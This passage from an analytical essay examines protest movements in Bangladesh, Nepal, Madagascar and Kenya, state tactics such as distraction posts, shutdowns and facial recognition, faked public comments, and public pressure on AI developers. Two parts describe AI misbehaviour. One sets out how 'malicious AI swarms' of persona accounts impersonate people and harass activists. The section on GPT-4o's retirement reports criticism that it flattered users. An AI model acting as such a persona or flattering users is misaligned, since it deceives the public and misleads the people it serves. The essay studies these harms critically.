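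The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), one of the country's two long-dominant parties, took power after that month's election. IANS's *Bangladesh* (2026) reported that its members declined to take the oath for the council that was supposed to carry out the reforms. The party's secretary general replied that the BNP remained committed to every provision the parties had agreed on, according to The Daily Star's *Opposition misleading people over July Charter* (2026). In September, analysts in the Bangla newspaper Naya Diganta thought that implementation depended mainly on the government's goodwill. The protesters had gone beyond joint opposition and helped produce a detailed program with a popular mandate, but carrying it out was up to the people whose power it would limit.

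Young Nepalis went online to plan a rally for September 8, 2025, against corruption, impunity and a ban on social media. Security forces killed 19 protesters. The next day, crowds burned state buildings and party offices, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli's government fell (Rana, 2026, *A generational change in Nepali politics*). The two days left 77 people dead. Thousands of young people then debated on Discord, a chat platform, whom to back as interim prime minister. They chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who then took the post.

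That debate is the best example of a digitally coordinated public agreeing on what to do rather than what to stop, but the question was unusually simple. Participants had to pick one person to serve a short term, mainly to hold an election. They didn't have to agree on a budget or supervise a ministry.

Karki's government held the election on March 5, 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won nearly two thirds of the seats, according to IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026). Its candidate Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister, and his government soon took Oli into custody.

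Six months later, injured protesters and bereaved families complained that the new government hadn't delivered the medical care, jobs and other support it had promised (*Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal’s politics*, The Kathmandu Post, 2026). An editorial in the same newspaper, *A year on after Nepal’s Gen Z protests*, urged the new leaders to stop bypassing due process. The families' complaint suggests that people who helped bring about the change of government have no special control over it, though six months is too short to call the government a failure.

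On September 25, 2025, protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar's capital. Within days, the UN human rights chief reported at least 22 dead and more than 100 injured, figures the government disputed. Paingotra (2026) writes in *Un an de Refondation* that repression had stalled the movement until soldiers from Capsat, an army unit, left their barracks to protect the demonstrators. President Andry Rajoelina fled on October 12, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). Capsat's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, became head of state and promised elections within two years.

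A year later he ruled out any "political dialogue". Oeil d'Afrique's *Transition à Madagascar* (2026) reported that no binding text holds him to the two-year limit, and that facilitators for the national consultation, the first step in his timetable, were still being trained. The authorities unveiled a monument to the dead, but Nciko, writing for Amnesty International in *Un an après le coup d’État militaire*, describes authoritarian practices that are destroying the young protesters' hopes.

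In all three countries, an organized group ended up in charge: an old party in Bangladesh, a new one in Nepal and an army unit in Madagascar. This fits Vincent Bevins's argument that groups already organized when a government begins to fall decide what comes next. Nepal's protesters have the best prospects so far, because voters chose the new government and can vote it out.

### What lay beneath the spontaneous cases

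Each of these movements built on something that already existed. Wikipedia had millions of readers and a community of editors who could debate a blackout, and the campaign against SOPA also had the support of technology companies, investors and established nonprofits.

In Kenya, the preparation was less visible. According to an essay in The Elephant, the methods used in the 2024 protests came from social justice centres, community groups in Nairobi's informal settlements that had opposed police violence for about a decade. Before a march in July 2020, they prepared an information pack with rules of conduct, emergency contacts, hashtags, a plan for who would tweet, and an offer of free lawyers. A similar pack circulated on the eve of the June 2024 protests. Members of the centres who knew how to dodge riot police in the city centre also helped first-time protesters.

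The resemblance doesn't prove that the 2024 organizers copied the centres, and the essay is plainly written to win the centres more credit. But some of the same people took part in both, so a connection is likely. Professionals supplied other skills. *The Gen-Z Uprising in Kenya* (Mutunga and Khalifa) mentions lawyers who got detainees out on bail and doctors who ran first-aid stations. *Mobilised vs Organised* (Muganda) adds chatbots that explained the bill and public databases of missing people.

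University students in Bangladesh already knew one another and had protested against the same quota in 2018. In Nepal, the Discord server belonged to Hami Nepal, a youth nonprofit with experience in disaster relief. In Madagascar, three city councillors made the first call to protest, and the arrest of two of them helped set off the unrest. Paingotra also asks who financed the influencers who spread the call.

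These cases suggest that a modest amount of organization, much of it built for other purposes, can be enough to stop a bill or topple a weakened government, but they don't show that a crowd can win without any. Most of these groups were good at gathering, informing and protecting people, but few had experience drafting laws or supervising officials. Mutunga and Khalifa conclude that the Kenyan movement has not yet produced lasting political structures.

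### When the fear of revolt works as oversight

So far I have counted only what movements won in public. That may underrate them, because officials who expect a revolt can drop a plan before anyone hears of it. If the threat of revolt always worked, there would be no protests to count. On this view, a public that can credibly block decisions again and again is already supervising the institution, and it can do so through its reputation alone, without an office or permanent staff.

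Kenya provides the best evidence. The economist XN Iraki finds in The Conversation's *Did Kenya's Gen Z protests achieve anything?* that the government has become far more careful about taxes since 2024 and has dropped or weakened several proposals. Young activists seem to use the threat of protest deliberately. An observer quoted in The Standard's *Dead or evolving?* thinks they now mobilize at strategic moments, such as debates on the finance bill, and then retreat.

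The finance bill even nearly meets all four tests of oversight. The government has to publish it, so the public gets the information. In May 2026, four days before the deadline for public comments, Churchill Ogutu, the head of research at an investment bank, gave a youth forum an online lecture on the seven tax laws the bill would amend. Kamau and Ngugi reported in *Tax Bill rebellion* that Parliament's own finance committee also attacked many of the measures. People remembered from 2024 what a bad verdict might lead to, and the next bill will come in a year.

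We can't tell how much of the retreat on phone duty was due to fear of protest. Kenya holds a general election in 2027, and politicians tend to avoid unpopular taxes before an election. The two explanations also overlap, since the protests may have convinced politicians that young people will vote.

Even if officials do fear a revolt, that fear affects some decisions much more than others. An official should drop a plan when the chance of a revolt multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than what the plan is worth. Suppose a visible tax is worth 50 to the government, a revolt would mean a loss of 400, and the chance of one is 20 percent. The expected loss is 80, so the official drops the tax. If an obscure fee would raise the same money with only a 5 percent chance of revolt, the expected loss is 20 and he goes ahead. If a few quiet years then lead him to cut his estimate for the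 tax from 20 percent to 10, its expected loss falls to 40 and he brings it back.

Something like this seems to have happened in Kenya. Iraki describes a shift from direct taxes toward levies, fees and charges, which attract less anger but still raise costs. The government also plans to borrow 90 percent of its 2026–27 deficit at home, compared with 70 percent in 2023–24, which may leave banks with less to lend to businesses. Spending has stayed high, though many protesters wanted it cut, so the threat has changed how the government raises money more than how much it spends.

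The threat of protest also failed to restrain the police. In June 2025 Kenyans returned to the streets, mainly over police violence, and at least 16 more people were killed, according to Amandla's *From Protest to Power*. The public can read an annual bill in advance and reject it, but it gets no such notice of police shootings. The killings also make the threat less credible, since people must risk more to join each new protest.

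The fear of revolt therefore works best as oversight when a decision is public before it takes effect, comes up on a regular schedule and can't be replaced by a less visible measure. It also helps if some people have the job of keeping watch, as the groups that fought SOPA still do. The threat must also come from the public. Randrianirina saw a crowd drive out his predecessor, yet a year later he refused to talk to his opponents. He may reasonably worry more about soldiers than about protesters, since Capsat's soldiers were decisive in his predecessor's fall.

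Decisions inside an AI company often don't meet the first condition. Neighbors can usually find out about a planned data center before anyone builds it. But nobody could have threatened a revolt over the break-ins by OpenAI's agents as they happened, because even the company didn't yet understand what was going on.

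## How states watch, outlast and imitate online publics

Kenya's president withdrew his tax bill in June 2024 and brought some of its proposals back in December, when there were fewer protests. Many governments can do the same, because a crowd that gathered within days may not gather again. They can also change the subject, cut off the internet, or identify protesters. Anyone with an interest in the outcome can flood a public debate with messages from invented people. AI makes some of these methods much cheaper and hardly affects others.

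### Waiting and changing the subject

A government risks little by waiting if unrest fades by itself. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tracked protests, demands and threats of protest in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. The correlation between unrest in one quarter and the next was 0.30. This means that if a prefecture had ten more incidents than usual in spring, we would expect about three more than usual in summer and, if the pattern held, one more in autumn. Police action and concessions probably caused some of that decline, so unrest would probably fade more slowly if the government only waited.

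Cameras make waiting safer for a government, since the police can go through the footage and find people after the crowd has gone home.

A state can make public attention to a complaint fade sooner by distracting people. China's government secretly pays for, or at least organizes, huge numbers of social media posts by people posing as ordinary users. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that these posts avoid arguing with skeptics, although most observers had assumed that they argued the government's side. The posts change the subject instead, since arguing would draw more attention to the complaint.

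Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract* describes how the three researchers found this out. They extracted nearly 44,000 fabricated posts from 2013 and 2014 from leaked emails between local offices and the propaganda department of one county in southeastern China. From these, they estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide. One county is a narrow base for a national total. The estimate also does not measure how many readers lost interest in a grievance because of the posts.

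Most of the writers were government employees posting in their spare time. If each post took a minute, 448 million posts would take about 7.5 million hours, or the work of some 3,700 full-time staff. A language model could do nearly all of that work, but the posts would still need readers. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, which found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome some of the limits of that operation, which relied on people to write and adjust everything.

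### Cutting the connection

The digital rights group Access Now and its partners count internet shutdowns, which range from blocking a single platform to disconnecting a whole country. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising repression meets global resistance*, recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. That is the highest total so far, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict triggered 125 shutdowns, more than any other cause. Protests triggered 64, in 19 countries.

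The total only roughly measures how much governments disrupted. A local outage and a national blackout each count once, and the figure rises when monitors get better at finding shutdowns. It can also be far too low. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* lists 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities in 2025, but mentions emerging evidence of hundreds or even thousands. The duration of shutdowns has changed more strikingly than their number. Seventy-five shutdowns continued from 2025 into 2026, compared with 54 a year earlier, and *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year.

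In January 2026, protests over the economy spread across Iran, partly through social media. The government killed thousands of people and shut down nearly all internet access for 20 days, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), a survey by the research group Freedom House. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, the authorities cut off most of the population again for about 88 days. By May, Iranian providers were selling access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who agreed to let the authorities monitor them.

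A shutdown normally hurts banks, shops and the government's own supporters, which gives officials a reason to end it. Selling access to a privileged few weakens that reason. Russia has tried something similar with a list of approved services that providers should keep running during a shutdown, although some listed websites reportedly failed.

Shutdowns can also backfire or come too late. A ban on social media was one of the grievances that brought young Nepalis into the streets in 2025. In Tanzania, people filmed killings by the authorities during a five-day blackout that October, and activists got the recordings out in small batches. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government had routinely cut connections during protests. After an uprising removed her, the country had its first year without a shutdown since 2016. The interim government reportedly banned shutdowns too, but Vesteinsson notes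 nobody has published the final text of the law.

AI matters least in internet shutdowns, because disconnecting a city doesn't require knowing what anyone in it is saying. But AI may give governments an alternative, since police who can identify individual organizers have less need to disconnect everyone. India's authorities have used both methods in Delhi. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reported shutdowns in parts of the city during a protest over the electoral roll, and police had used facial recognition to watch a student protest that summer.

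### What facial recognition does to later protest

The student movement began as a joke. After India's chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches, somebody founded the Cockroach Janta Party, a play on the name of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. Then the authorities voided the results of the national medical entrance exam, which about 2.2 million students had taken, after a leak. In June 2026 tens of thousands of them gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, to demand the education minister's resignation.

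*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes AI-enabled street cameras, drones and a police van that compared faces with police databases in real time. A 19-year-old who protests regularly told Inzamam and Kar that he saw police at a metro station detaining students they had recognized from footage. He said he always felt watched but kept going. A case before the Delhi High Court challenges the surveillance. India has no dedicated law on facial recognition (Kava and Karunakaran, *Explained*).

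*AI-tocracy* offers better evidence than one student's persistence on whether surveillance deters other people from protesting. Beraja and colleagues matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records showing where and when local police and security agencies had bought facial recognition.

The researchers first asked whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something varies, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand. Still, an unseen local change could have caused both the unrest and the spending, so the researchers also examined unrest that depended on the weather. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder and rain, helped determine whether unrest broke out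 in a particular prefecture. This weather-dependent unrest was followed by a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing places that have it with places that don't would be a misleading test of whether it works. The researchers instead looked at weather that tends to bring unrest, and found that it brought less where police already had more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by half or more where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The result for other public bodies makes it less likely that places with modern, competent governments simply had less unrest.

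The result is less secure than one from a true experiment, because only the weather was random, not which police forces bought more. It is also imprecise, since allowing for sampling error, the reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues provide a measured example of the improved repression that Chenoweth considers a possible reason for the falling success rate of mass movements. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

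The purchases also helped the firms that make the technology. A firm released about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Such contracts also tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same economists, covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did trade in other advanced technologies. These purchases coincided with a broader decline in the buyers' political institutions. Unlike the earlier study of China, this one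 doesn't test whether the equipment reduced later protest.

Mature democracies watch protesters as well. Vesteinsson reports extensive federal surveillance of online activists who mobilized against immigration enforcement in Minnesota. In late 2022, David Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked Americans about a hypothetical government system that combined facial recognition with official databases. Among those told that it could identify people at unauthorized protests, 41 percent approved. Within that group, approval was 51 percent among people over 60 and 33 percent among those under 30. In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022*, Karpa warns of a ratchet effect in which a government that builds such a system passes it on to its successors, whatever they want to use it for.

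### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

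Both sides of the FCC's 2017 net neutrality proceeding had fake comments. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal. About 9.3 million others supported the existing rules, and a 19-year-old college student submitted about 7.7 million of those, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes the remainder to unknown sources. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) reports that the industry's contractors impersonated millions of real Americans and that the investigation also found half a million fake letters to Congress.

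The two sets of fakes distorted the result even though they took opposite sides, because adding similar numbers to both sides makes a lopsided split look closer. Roughly four million comments were genuine. Suppose 3.2 million of those supported net neutrality and 1 million opposed it, a split of 76 percent to 24. Adding the fakes brings the totals to 12.5 million and 9.5 million, or 57 percent to 43.

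The FCC repealed the rules. Fortune (2017) noted that the agency had refused to cooperate with the attorney general's investigation, and cited an argument that a discredited comment system would help the industry. The industry would still have its paid lobbyists if nobody trusted the comments.

### AI personas

People passed off fake comments as real in the FCC's comment system without using a language model. A model would mainly make such fakes harder to detect. Investigators often catch fake accounts by noticing that they behave too similarly to be independent, but a model can give each account its own history, slang and posting hours.

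Schroeder and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in *Science*, call a coordinated group of such accounts a malicious AI swarm. The accounts keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to how people respond. They need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. A swarm could plant the same opinion in unconnected communities, making it look as if many people had reached it independently. It could also harass one activist or journalist from thousands of accounts until that person gave up.

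Fake personas can sway the decisions of a movement without membership as well as damage its public image. If a few thousand convincing ones had joined the Discord debate over Nepal's interim prime minister, the real participants might have backed somebody else's candidate. A union that votes by membership card is much less exposed to this.

So far, the case for worry consists largely of predictions. Schroeder and colleagues describe their claims about harm to democracy as conditional. They can document only faked audio and video in several 2024 election campaigns, laboratory studies in which language models changed people's firmly held beliefs, and a network of pro-Kremlin websites that seem designed to get into AI training data. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still calls full swarm capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched"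 and asks researchers to work out how to measure them. The FCC consultation is therefore still better evidence of the damage than any known swarm.

### When officials can discount everyone

If an official knew that exactly 18 million of 22 million comments were fake, she could subtract them and take the other 4 million seriously. But if she knows only that between 2 million and 21 million are fake, the genuine comments could number anywhere from 1 million to 20 million. In terms of the signaling model, a movement with no supporters can now produce large numbers almost as easily as one with millions of them.

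Officials who would rather not listen to online critics may welcome doubt about what is real. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí has a new law against AI disinformation that exempts journalism, but in May 2026 the authorities used it to detain two online journalists, apparently because they had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. Schroeder and colleagues add that some people who run fake accounts may want to be caught, because exposure makes people suspicious of real users too.

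Activists' own use of AI adds to the confusion. Kenyans used chatbots to explain the 2024 finance bill, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools, if users disclose them, could help people who lack time or aren't fluent in the language to take part. A model can also do some of the dull work that crowds struggle to assign. The nurse with a million signatures could use one to compare a developer's 200-page safety report with its earlier promises and get a list of discrepancies the same afternoon. But she couldn't use it to find out what the developer had left out, and the model might be made by that developer or a competitor.

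A comment that a real nurse wrote with a chatbot's help may look just like one attributed to a nurse who doesn't exist. Screening out text that looks AI-written would disadvantage the people whom the tools help most. An agency that wants to know how many people support something has to verify the commenters, and every way of doing that reduces their privacy somewhat.

### Proving that supporters exist

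Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to show that an account belongs to a real, unique human without revealing which one. Typically, an organization checks each person once, using an identity document or a scan of the face or eye, and issues a cryptographic credential. A petition site can then accept one signature per credential without learning anyone's name. People give up some privacy during the check, because somebody has to handle their documents or scans. Schroeder and colleagues favor verified but anonymous accounts, but they warn that millions of people online have no identification and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Owners can also lend their credentials to bots.

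Age checks on social media use similar documents and scans, so they give some idea of what could go wrong. Discord disclosed in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor might have exposed 70,000 photos of government IDs. A Turkish bill would run age checks through a state identity portal, linking every social media account to a real name in a country that routinely jails people for what they post. The checks also fail to keep many children out. In one early survey of Australians under 16, 85 percent said they were still using social media after the ban.

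A verified petition system would compare signers with an official list such as the electoral roll. Legislators could then see how many signers live in their districts, which most online petitions can't show. But the state would also get a list of people who oppose it on a particular issue. Checking only a random sample would expose fewer people. If an agency contacted 1,000 of a million signers by post and found that 19 percent were real, it could estimate that about 190,000 signatures were genuine, give or take 24,000. However, every signer would still have to give an address, and genuine signers who ignored the letter would make the estimate too low.

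Groups that meet in person can show that their members are real without scans or databases. People who meet every month know that the others exist, and officials can attend and count them. Attending also takes more effort than signing a petition, so it is stronger evidence of commitment. But meetings are easy to infiltrate, states have reason to seize membership lists, and members who march together face the same camera surveillance as the students in Delhi. As officials learn to ignore online numbers, movements will have more reason to gather in person, where facial recognition works best.

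Courts can reduce that risk. In 1956 Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state, at a time when a Black member whose name became public could be fired or worse. The organization refused, and in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the US Supreme Court ruled that it could keep its list private.

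## What makes AI developers and public agencies give way

Officials and executives can disregard a million signatures, but some have given way in disputes over AI, a few within days. To find out why, Pi and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes, whose targets include an airline, a hospital, police forces, welfare agencies and AI companies.

The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They added cases from news coverage and two earlier academic studies, and had 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable institution, and dropped manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online complaints. They stopped at 43 cases, when further ones no longer added anything new.

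### How institutions resist, and when they stop

The institutions in the study usually pushed back first. Pi and colleagues sort what they did into six kinds of response:

| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot "a separate legal entity" after it misled a customer about a fare. |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot. |
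| Limit who can bring a challenge | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it. |
| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust". |
| Keep information secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed a French fine for its monitoring of warehouse workers and kept up the monitoring meanwhile. |

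Several of these arguments failed. A court rejected Clearview's argument, and a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer. But challengers had to spend time and money defeating these arguments, and people with little of either may give up.

Five factors affected whether an institution eventually gave way:

- whether people could trace a concrete harm to a particular decision
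- whether the challengers formed a coalition and attracted attention
- what giving way would cost the institution, and whether it had another way to do the job
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a ruling
- how the challengers framed the dispute, for instance as the denial of a fair hearing instead of a technical error

Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. They compare two disputes in which the harm was well documented and the challengers had organized support. In the first, authors sued Anthropic for training its models on pirated books. The court could enforce payment, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. In the second, European regulators fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024 for misusing people's data. Clearview has largely avoided paying by arguing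 that it has no presence in Europe and is outside the regulators' jurisdiction.

The five factors are best treated as hypotheses, because the researchers worked them out after they knew how most of the cases had ended. A proper test would have to measure the factors before the outcome, as with Tufekci's idea of capacity.

### Why 43 cases don't give a success rate

By the study's coding, 16 of the 43 disputes (37 percent) led the institution to abandon the contested system or practice. This rate cannot be meaningfully compared with Chenoweth's slightly lower success rate for the mass movements of the 2010s.

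The sample includes only well-documented disputes, and people are more likely to document a dispute that got results. Some cases came from research on institutions that had decided to discontinue an algorithm, which gave successful challenges an extra way into the sample. Suppose there were 1,000 disputes and challengers won 100. If reporters and researchers wrote up half of the wins but only 5 percent of the 900 failures, the record would contain 50 wins and 45 failures. The success rate calculated from that record would be 53 percent, when the true rate was 10 percent.

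The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction in places, because an institution that quietly fixes a problem after a private complaint leaves no public record. The coding is rough too. The study lists a set of wage lawsuits against McDonald's as resolved in the year they began, but its summary describes the proceedings as ongoing. The sample can still show which responses and outcomes exist, and let us compare cases that went differently.

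### The exam algorithm and the Idaho formula

In 2020 the pandemic stopped British students from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, so England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades that teachers had proposed, and students at state schools suffered most. Students protested and threatened to sue, and within days the government scrapped the results and used the teachers' grades.

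Pi and colleagues single out three other disputes that ended as quickly. Stanford Health Care stopped using an algorithm that had left frontline staff out of its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. The National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot after it gave users weight-loss tips. In South Korea, Scatter Lab took down Lee Luda, a chatbot that had produced hate speech and drawn on private data from a dating app. In each dispute the harm was immediate, everybody could see who had made the decision, and the institution could easily back down, as the British government could because it already had the teachers' grades on file.

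But challengers don't always win the disputes that end quickly. The study marks 13 disputes as over within the year they began, and in three of those, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the challengers got nothing or a symbolic response. Quick wins can also be weakened later. In 2019, after a campaign by 26 local organizations, San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition. In March 2024, voters approved a measure that lets the police adopt a new surveillance tool and seek approval up to a year later.

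Idaho's dispute took much longer. In 2012 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the state over a formula that set care budgets for disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. When the state said the formula was a trade secret, the plaintiffs argued instead that, whatever the formula contained, Idaho had violated their right to due process by cutting people's budgets without giving them a meaningful chance to object. A settlement in 2017 required the state to replace the formula and improve appeals. By March 2025 it still hadn't done so, and a judge held the health department in contempt and appointed a special master to check compliance. The replacement was still unfinished in 2026.

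The students had advantages that the Idaho plaintiffs lacked. They all received their results on the same day, so ministers faced a large, angry group at once, and many of the students had parents who vote. Idaho's cuts affected far fewer people, and the state had no substitute ready.

The Idaho plaintiffs came closer to oversight than the students did. The students won one decision about one year's grades, followed by some resignations and a parliamentary inquiry. The plaintiffs won a settlement that a court could enforce. Eight years later, when probably few people outside the state were following the case, the judge could still question and penalize the department. But the delay shows that an agency can be slow to obey a court even under a decade of pressure.

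### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

AI developers depend on users, who can complain and leave. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had grown attached to one of them, GPT-4o, and found it warmer than its replacement. They protested on Reddit and X, and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying customers. He later said the company would give plenty of notice if it ever removed the model again.

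This concession was easy for OpenAI because it still had the old model and only had to switch it back on, just as the British government already had teachers' grades to use. The protest also came when the company wanted good publicity for a new product.

The concession lasted six months. In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks, and it did so in February despite a second round of protest. The company said that by then only 0.1 percent of users chose the model on a given day. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million soon afterwards, so 0.1 percent would be roughly 250,000 people. That many people would make an enormous street protest, but losing them all as users would hardly affect OpenAI.

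Customers may also want something that other people consider harmful. Critics had faulted GPT-4o for flattering its users and agreeing with them too readily. The users who won its return were pressing for a product they liked, and nobody had consulted the relatives or colleagues of people who relied on it.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, wanted OpenAI to change its politics, which is harder than restoring a product. On February 27, 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the military's classified networks, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*.

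The contract drew attention to the boycott, but the campaign had other grievances too. Resist and Unsubscribe, a campaign that urged people to drop several technology companies that February, recommended QuitGPT because of donations to President Trump and work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, without mentioning the Pentagon. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, and was its largest donor in 2025, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

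Users responded immediately to the Pentagon deal. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that Americans' deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on February 28 from the day before, when day-to-day changes had averaged 9 percent. Downloads fell 13 percent the same day, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775 percent.

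A large percentage rise can involve few people. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295 percent rise means about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. After the backlash, ContentGrip counted 250.5 million daily users and described ChatGPT as still dominating the market.

By June the organizers claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, equal to about 0.3 percent of those daily users. On a later site, Bleeding the Future, the same organizers refer to "millions" who deleted ChatGPT. Neither figure measures canceled subscriptions. Some people who pledged must have been using the free version, and some probably never canceled. Even if all 700,000 had been paying $20 a month and left, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year in revenue.

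OpenAI kept the contract, but within days Altman conceded that the company had rushed the deal and said it was adding wording to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. That was a real concession on one of the two points over which Anthropic had been blacklisted. OpenAI employees and outside lawyers were also criticizing the deal, so the boycott was not the only pressure on the company.

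Outsiders also find it very hard to check what the company agreed to. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described documents that The Intercept, an investigative news site, had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One was a heavily redacted, expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon, which called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the expansion on February 6, three weeks before the boycott took off.

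OpenAI said it had rejected the clause and the document was an early draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. If a news organization with lawyers can't establish which version the two sides signed, someone deciding whether to resubscribe can't either.

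### Boycott or competition?

Daily US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, passed ChatGPT's for the first time on February 28, and Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US store. Downloads count new users, not existing ones, so ChatGPT could fall behind in downloads and still have far more users.

Some of Claude's growth had little to do with QuitGPT. Its downloads had already jumped 37 percent on the Friday, when Anthropic's fight with the government was the main news and few people could have reacted to OpenAI's deal. People well outside the boycott also admired Anthropic's refusal, including a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, wrote that OpenAI may have handed its biggest rival a victory. OpenAI loses the same revenue whatever a customer's reason for leaving, but the reason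 matters a great deal to anyone planning the next boycott, because organizers can't arrange for a competitor to take a popular stand on the same day.

Uninstalls in June 2026 would be a better test of the campaign's own strength. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) found QuitGPT still active then, with broader complaints about OpenAI's power and ambitions. If uninstalls also rose during a campaign push in a week without news about Anthropic, the boycott probably caused the rise.

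The two forces also depend on each other. A boycott is much easier to join when there is a good substitute, and without Claude or another rival, QuitGPT would have been asking people to give up chatbots altogether. That limits the boycott to issues on which the companies differ. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all signed Pentagon deals in 2025, so someone who objected to any military use of AI would have gained little by switching among them. Switching would also do little for someone who objects to how fast the whole industry is moving.

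QuitGPT's organizers avoided the tactical freeze by assembling a coalition of more than 50 groups, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organization. The coalition asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC (a fund that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections). The organizers no longer rely on hundreds of thousands of strangers each keeping a promise to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

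### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

Employees can put more pressure on a developer than customers can. In 2018 Google was helping the US military analyze drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Thousands of its employees signed a letter against the work, and some resigned. Within months Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

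A few years later Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus. Workers at both companies feared that Israel would use the services against Palestinians, and published an anonymous letter asking the companies to cancel the contract. This time Google kept the contract, and in 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins at its offices.

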